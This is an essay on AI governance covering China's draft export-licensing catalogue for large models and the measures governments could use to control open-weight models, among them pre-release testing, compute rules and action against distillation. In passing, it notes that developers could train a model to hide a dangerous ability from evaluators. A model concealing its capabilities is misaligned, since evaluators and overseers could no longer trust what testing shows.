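Most of China's leading AI companies publish the weights of their models, and the Chinese government encourages this. In October 2026, it proposed requiring companies to get an export licence before sending their most capable models abroad. Companies that publish the weights would get the licence automatically, so the proposal would change little at first. But it would give officials a chance to stop a release before anyone abroad had a copy.

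### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the companies as fast followers that gave up revenue to win users' trust and global recognition. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that they are short of chips. A company has to divide its chips between training its next model and answering users' requests, but when a foreign host runs the published weights, the host supplies the chips. Publishing also attracts investors and staff, as DeepSeek showed with R1 in January 2025.

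Open models also benefit the Chinese state. R1 convinced foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, that China was not as far behind as they had thought. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese models may think better of China, and that users of Alibaba's Qwen models may buy its cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices, which may please Chinese leaders who resent US limits on chip sales.

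The available evidence suggests that many people abroad use these models. By August 2025, developers had shared more modified versions of Qwen than of Llama, and the leading American companies lost much of their share on OpenRouter in the first half of 2026. Neither fact directly measures the use of Chinese models, because one person can upload many versions of a model and some of OpenRouter's customers may have switched to other American models.

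### Openness and control in Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed to open weights regardless of the risks.

Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi went on to say that countries must "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" covers more than publishing weights, and it comes from a 2017 government plan written before modern language models existed. Chinese policy has also long paired development with security, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI gives them equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government wants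 both and has not decided what to do when they conflict.

Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason for officials to stop open releases than fear that dissidents will use the models. He doubts the dissident explanation, which foreign commentators often favor, because people in China have to verify their identity to use the large online platforms, which the state monitors, and Chinese models have some political censorship built into the weights. Running the best ones at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

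Webster argues that officials could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't, so they can't have considered the risk unacceptable. That is reasonable, although they may not have examined each model closely. He also wrote in August, before Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on the Firefox browser.

### The draft export catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, when the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. According to ChinaTalk, most additions in recent years have concerned materials such as rare earths and magnets, where China dominates world production.

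On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions in Announcement 48, and 23 of them concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies in the prohibited class and 17 in the restricted class.

| Class | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Large models trained on China's "core data"; AI that writes and alters malicious code; AI agents for defence, vital infrastructure or core government work | Nobody may export the technology |
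| Restricted | The core technology of leading large models; models trained on "important data"; AI that helps find software flaws; designs for advanced chips | Exporters need a licence |

These classes are still proposals, but a temporary duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the new catalogue comes into force, companies have to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration applies in four cases:

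- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- A foreign person or company becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology.
- The ministry specifically asks for registration.

The third case resembles the sale of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* reports that the authorities also barred its chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. Under the new catalogue, officials could treat such a sale as an export even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

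ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration requirement. It thinks the ministry wants data on actual exports before it decides what to license. The public could comment until 15 November. No final catalogue is on record yet, and registration is required until one takes effect.

### Which models would need a licence?

The restrictions on a leading model would cover more than its finished weights. They would also apply to important intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, the design, and methods for making the model train or run faster. ChinaTalk's close reading of the draft finds that a model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

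- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capability is "global leading", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

Press accounts differ on whether these tests apply only to models trained on important data. China's cyberspace regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes restrictions on models that are trained on important data and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats the data and the thresholds as separate grounds for restriction.

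Shivam's version is right. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the draft lists important data as a separate entry, so a small model trained on such data could need a licence, and so could a very large model trained without any.

The entry on important data has two exceptions. The first covers publicly available data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the company takes security precautions, the model doesn't reproduce the data, and the data hasn't substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field it came from. If officials measured the share in tokens, a company training on 40 trillion tokens could include up to 40 billion tokens of important data. A model that met the conditions would still need a licence if it passed one of the three tests for leading models.

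The parameter test matters most now. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's figures, reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the compute threshold. But four Chinese models have more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

A model can pass one test and fail the other because large Chinese models typically use only a small part of their weights for each token. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters and, as its name indicates, uses 95 billion of them at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, training would have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter for each token would have taken 5.8 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold.

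Developers could avoid the parameter test by keeping a model just under two trillion, but they may not want to. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is much vaguer. The ranking can be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree. A cheap, fairly weak model could qualify because it was popular.

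Timing is also a problem because outsiders usually rank a model after its release. A company that publishes weights immediately would have to guess whether the model will reach the top ten. By the time the rankings appeared, the weights would already be public and outside the controls. The test works better for a model that its developer first offers as a service.

### What the draft exempts or makes easier

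The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reaches people abroad. The Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters on 16 October distinguish these cases:

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls on models |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls on models |
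| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| As weights handed privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says that companies with an automatic licence can basically export as soon as they report. It promises the same treatment for several other activities, including work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, would get further help.

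Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks it is unclear what the quick procedure will mean in practice. Colville warns that the rules could delay or prevent agreements between Chinese companies and global cloud providers. Once the weights are public, a provider can download them without the developer's help, so delays would matter more if the provider wanted the weights before publication or needed the developer's unpublished code to run the model efficiently.

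Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could use a restricted model over the internet without a licence, but its developer would need one to publish the weights. This is almost the reverse of the US directive on Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, which restricted access over the internet but not the publication of weights.

### Is first publication an export?

The draft appears to treat the first publication of a restricted model's weights as an export. It exempts technology already in the public domain, which new weights are not. The ministry also offers automatic licences for "open-sourcing" AI technology, which would be unnecessary if open-sourcing weren't an export. OhmyNews interprets the proposal the same way.

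On this reading, the Chinese position is closer to the Dutch government's in the bird flu dispute than to the American publication exclusion.

The temporary registration rules are less explicit, since open-sourcing is not one of the four listed cases. But publishing weights arguably falls under the second case, because an open licence allows people abroad to use them. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

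Companies seem to be taking the safer view. On 22 October, an account run by China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This shows that registration need not take long. The companies may have registered only the licensing agreements, so the report doesn't prove that open-sourcing requires registration. DeepSeek had published no model above two trillion parameters by then, so it may have registered under another test or as a precaution.

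Investors seemed relieved. MiniMax's shares rose by almost 17% that Friday and Z.ai's by more than 8%, 聯合新聞網's *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權* reports.

A company might also publish weights on a Chinese website first and argue that they were public before anyone took them abroad. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and a website that foreigners can reach makes that possible immediately. Officials would therefore have good reason to reject the argument, but they don't address it in their answers.

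### Kimi K3 and a larger successor

Kimi K3 is over the size limit, but Moonshot published its weights in July, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. People who have K3 can keep using and sharing it.

The exemption covers only what Moonshot has published. The company might need a licence to give a foreign cloud provider its unpublished training code or its methods for running K3 faster. Large hosts already need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3. An agreement that only permits use of the public weights would probably transfer no restricted technology, but one that includes technical help might.

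Suppose Moonshot trains a model with five trillion parameters and releases it as it did K3, first as a service and then, eleven days later, as weights. It could open the service to foreigners without a licence, but it would need one before publishing the weights, because the model would be over the size limit and not yet public. Under the ministry's promise, Moonshot would report the release and get the licence automatically.

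If Moonshot had trained the model on core data, the model would be in the prohibited class, which can't get automatic licences. A strong ability to attack computers might also cause problems, since the draft prohibits exports of AI that generates malicious code and restricts AI that helps find software flaws. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a system's class may depend on whether it is mainly meant for sensitive purposes. A general model might therefore escape the ban even if it could write malicious code, depending on the final wording.

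The proposal gives Moonshot a reason to publish large models soon. ChinaTalk points out that a company can avoid the new licence by publishing a large model before the catalogue takes effect, though it may still have to register in the meantime.

### Why does the government want these controls?

The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. It gives security as one reason for the AI entries, since criminals or other non-state groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack vital infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The ministry also wants AI to stay under human control. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks the revision is "more than routine maintenance" because it targets industries where China has a growing lead.

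Fear of misuse explains the ban on exporting malicious-code technology, but not the treatment of open weights. The draft makes it easier to publish a model than to sell it privately to one known customer, even though a criminal can download a published model as easily as a university can. In its answers, the ministry doesn't mention a safety test as a condition of the automatic licence.

China's wish to keep companies and technical knowledge at home better explains the difference. A developer that publishes weights gives away one finished model but usually keeps the training data and code it needs to make the next one. A foreign company that buys the developer gets all of these, and often the staff. In *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, the state newspaper Global Times complains that US investment rules have led some American funds to make Chinese companies leave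 China. It cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its team and technology to the United States. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Global Times reports that Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, argues that the catalogue helps prevent China's best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

Chinese leaders may not see commerce and security as separate reasons. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi called the protection of intellectual property a matter of national security. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia instead sees the proposal as a response to Western countries' own demands for control over AI and other important technologies. The timing fits, since the proposal came four months after the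 US order on Anthropic's models, but this doesn't explain why the draft is so lenient towards open releases.

Officials might stop granting the licence automatically and start examining applications if a Chinese model helped someone attack targets in China. Webster thinks this kind of event might change their minds. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that the government is showing it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

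## What can a government control without banning open models?

No major government has banned open-weight models, but some American politicians want to keep Chinese ones out of the United States. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI models from China, including open ones, according to Just Security. When officials returned to the idea in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports. Governments also have narrower options, most of which apply before the weights are public or to something other than the weights.

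### What a ban would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answers depend on which activity the law forbids.

| Forbidden activity | Who has to obey | How officials would find violations | Effect on a foreign release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers in the country | By watching public releases | None |
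| Hosting weights, or running them for customers | Model-sharing sites and cloud companies | By checking what these companies offer | Copies remain on foreign sites |
| Having or using weights | Everyone in the country | By searching private computers | Illegal to use, but easy to hide |

A ban on publishing would be the easiest control to enforce, because few companies train large models and they announce their releases, but it would achieve the least while Moonshot and Alibaba kept publishing.

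An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban could reach foreign models too. Criminals would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a company such as Amazon to run them, and American law applies to both. The essay compares this with gun control, which governments enforce although some criminals still find guns. The comparison works best for the largest models. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, but running it takes far more equipment than most people own. The comparison works less well for Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers.

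Hosts could recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the hash. Officials could check whether a modified model resembles the banned one, but only if they could examine the modified model, and people can run models on private computers that are offline.

A ban on Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises two unclear cases, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved and a modified version on a European site. Congress could borrow the EU's test and count a modified model as new if the modification used a third of the original training compute. Hardly any modified versions would meet that threshold, so the ban would cover nearly all American products built on Chinese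 weights.

There are many such products. Nearly half the founders in a survey cited by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A ban on use would therefore mainly affect ordinary businesses.

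Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many people need and few suppliers control. Advanced chips are the clearest example. Others include large hosts and developers that have not yet published their models.

### Testing models before release

A law could require developers to have any model above a capability threshold tested before they publish it. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it, so the law would need a quick way to decide which models need a full test. Training compute could serve as a first screen, followed by a short set of standard tasks. Evaluators would then fine-tune the flagged models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

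A law that relied on compute alone would miss small models trained on biological data. NTIA noted in 2024 that restricting such models could make it harder to design and obtain biological weapons. To cover them, the law would need a separate screen based on the contents of the training data.

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight AI, proposes tiers of release in which developers can release a model more openly if they rigorously assess its risks and demonstrate its safety. The report also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. Without one, a developer could spend months on tests and still not know whether officials would object.

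The government could require domestic developers to test their models, which would take them time. If failing a test blocked publication, officials would gain power over what people may publish, which is why Vagle wants First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme. Tests can miss a dangerous ability because evaluators overlook it, the developer trained the model to hide it, or someone later finds a better way to bring it out. Foreign developers could ignore the requirement, and even if the government forbade domestic hosts to offer untested models, people could still download them from abroad.

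### Delays and vetted access

A staged release gives defenders access to a model before its weights are public, while everyone else waits. This suits cyber risks better than biological ones. It works only with developers who agree to it or whom the law can compel, and it loses most of its value if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first.

Vetted access would give the weights only to verified people for approved uses. Özcan's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* compares this with restricted medical databases but says that applying the principle to AI would need careful new design. One difficulty is that a single leak can make the weights available to everyone else. Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network.

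The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If 200 laboratories received the weights and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. Developers could reduce this risk by letting researchers examine and fine-tune the weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy. That would allow most of the experiments that safety researchers want, but the developer could refuse access.

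### Duties on hosts and liability for harm

Governments could require hosts to check their customers' identities, look for signs of attacks and remove models that fail a safety test. These rules would cover many users of very large models, whoever made the models. Honest customers would lose some privacy, which matters because many choose open weights to keep their data to themselves. Serious criminals could use a foreign host or buy their own hardware, although either would take time or money.

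Liability makes someone pay for harm after it happens. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal and supports open weights, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that responsibility should depend on who has meaningful control, not only on who released the model. A developer would answer for careless testing, a host for ignoring obvious abuse, and a user for the crime itself. This divides responsibility fairly, but it leaves a gap when an anonymous user runs a model at home and nobody can catch them.

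Courts also can't make a company pay more than it has. If a start-up with $50 million published a model that helped someone do $10 billion of damage, the victims could recover at most 0.5% of their losses from it. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would have to price a disaster that has never happened. Developers might respond to strict liability by adding use restrictions to their licences or by no longer publishing weights. Volunteers would probably stop publishing first, since they earn no income from a model to offset the risk.

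### Chips and rented computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented computing could provide a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk points out that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

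A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide case by case, and commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

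The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share work are counted together, and that the rule can apply to chips already installed. Operators that served restricted companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries who train models for restricted companies. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, officials will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

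The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they report how the chips are used.

A rough calculation shows that the threshold can slow the training of new models but does almost nothing about the misuse of existing ones. If each H100 completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would complete about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of China's largest, would therefore take them about two years. But the same chips could fine-tune a large published model on 300 million tokens of biology text in about five minutes.

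The new rule may slow two developers of open-weight models, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an early Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November but fell behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. One source thought the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Since the delay began before the rule took effect, the rule can't have caused all of it.

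Moonshot depends more on rented computing. If it loses all its overseas capacity, it expects major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months, and one source estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies to data centres anywhere, so this would help only if Moonshot stayed below the threshold, its suppliers obtained licences, or it evaded the checks.

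Chinese companies can also use domestic chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its processors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but China to become less vulnerable to such restrictions over time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that export controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power, but that DeepSeek still built highly competitive models, partly because more efficient methods can replace some chips.

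The rule may also face a legal challenge. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department's lawyers once concluded that the department had no authority to license rented computing. According to WilmerHale, the department had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

Nobody loses the right to publish or use a model under this rule, but it burdens some parties, including data centres that have to investigate their customers and countries that receive fewer chips. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters. The rule also delays harmless Chinese models as much as dangerous ones, because it regulates computing power regardless of what a model can do.

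### Action against distillation

Developers who distil a closed model on an industrial scale typically send it huge numbers of questions, often through accounts that hide who they are. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

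Companies can look for suspicious patterns of questions, close the accounts behind them, and hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Governments can help by punishing the organisers or letting companies share what they find. Chan expects these measures to affect some Chinese developers sooner than the chip rule will. Answers from other models are most useful in post-training, the stage that refines a model for specific tasks, whereas computing power matters most in the long first stage of training.

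Developers who can no longer train on one model's answers can turn to another's. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If a developer distils an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody else can see the questions it asks the model.

Efforts to stop fraudulent distillation may require honest customers to prove their identity and may deny them access to a model's reasoning, which helps them check its answers. A badly drafted law could also prohibit ordinary distillation, which many developers use to make small, cheap models. The Atlantic Council wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code", and officials can apply that approach to distillation by punishing fraud without restricting the resulting model. If they also punished people who merely downloaded the model, they would in effect ban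 it.

### A trade of antitrust protection for open releases

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour. This would let them cooperate against security threats, including distillation and theft of their models, without being accused of forming a cartel. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that laboratories claiming this protection should, in exchange, have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models had passed independent risk tests.

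The institute argues that developers can't plan around American open releases because they are voluntary and irregular. Developers choose Chinese models partly because the licence terms are more generous. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases have Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones. A regular supply of tested American models would give businesses an alternative, and the government wouldn't have to forbid anything.

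The institute admits that the acceptable range is narrow. A model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that competitors could copy the developer's best work. As open-weight models improve, a release would have to be stronger to compete, which may make it too dangerous to publish. Unless the law defined "capable", a laboratory could also publish a mediocre model and keep the protection. Companies allowed to discuss security together could find it easier to agree on prices or release dates, so officials would need to supervise what they shared.

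The trade would increase the supply of tested models, but it would bind only laboratories that wanted the protection. A company such as Moonshot could still publish untested models.

### Defences outside the model

Some measures make an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses. Governments can pay people to maintain important open-source programs, and they can help hospitals replace old equipment. Browser developers can deliver fixes to users faster, which would make exploits like GLM-5.3's harder.

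Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the sequences of known dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. This screening could stop an attacker who has good instructions but no material. It can fail if the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen, splits the order between several suppliers, makes the DNA on their own machine, or uses a sequence that the screening program doesn't recognise.

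These defences don't restrict AI users' freedom, though scientists who order DNA lose some time and privacy. They also protect against attackers who use closed models or no model at all. But they take years to put in place and have to cover almost everyone, since an attacker needs only one unscreened supplier or one unpatched hospital.

### One dangerous model under three schemes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American company finds before release that its new model can turn 1,000 unknown flaws in widely used programs into working attacks. If defenders can use the model, they eliminate half of the remaining flaws each month. A foreign company will publish an equally capable model after five months whatever the American company does.

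| Scheme | What the company does | When attackers get such a model | Flaws left at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory test that can block publication | Keeps the model unused | After 5 months | 1,000 |
| The same test | Offers the model to defenders as a service | After 5 months | 31 |
| Staged release with a three-month delay | Gives defenders access, then publishes | After 3 months | 125 |
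| Liability only, company with large assets | Probably delays and gives defenders access | After 3 to 5 months | 31 to 125 |
| Liability only, company with few assets | May publish immediately | At once | 1,000 |

Blocking the release has no lasting benefit if defenders can't use the model either, because the foreign release then exposes the same 1,000 flaws. The staged release exposes more flaws than blocking the release while giving defenders access, but it gives everyone the weights two months earlier. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much honest users benefit from those two months. The effect of liability is the hardest to predict because it depends on how much the company has to lose.

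The example overstates the benefit of delay, because real defenders rarely work at such a steady pace and some old equipment never gets a patch. If the foreign model appeared after one month instead of five, about 500 flaws would remain under either scheme that gave defenders access. A government would then gain more from helping defenders work faster than from extending the American company's delay.

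### Which measures leave people free to use a model for any purpose?

Many of these measures are compatible with freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, because freedom 0 limits the conditions developers may put on users and doesn't require anyone to publish.

| Measure | Is use for any purpose still possible? |
|---|---|
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Yes, for anyone who has the weights and the hardware |
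| Action against covert distillation | Yes, if it doesn't extend to people who use the resulting model |
| Patching and DNA screening | Yes |
| Tests and delays before release | Yes, once the developer publishes the weights |
| The Manhattan Institute's trade | Yes, if the licence is permissive |
| Liability for users who commit crimes | Yes, because the licence imposes no conditions |
| Liability for developers | Yes in principle, but it encourages restrictive licences |
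| Duties on hosts | Yes on a private computer, but a host may refuse |
| Vetted access to weights | No, because someone has to approve the use |
| Ban on having or using weights | No |

A test that can block a model's publication is the hardest control to classify. It doesn't change the licence, but the freedom to use the weights means little to people who can't get them. Open-source developers could accept such a test more easily if the government applied it to few models, published the criteria and lifted the restriction once an equally capable model was freely available. A vetted-access scheme can't meet the open-source standard, however fairly officials run it, because recipients aren't allowed to choose how they use the model or to share copies.
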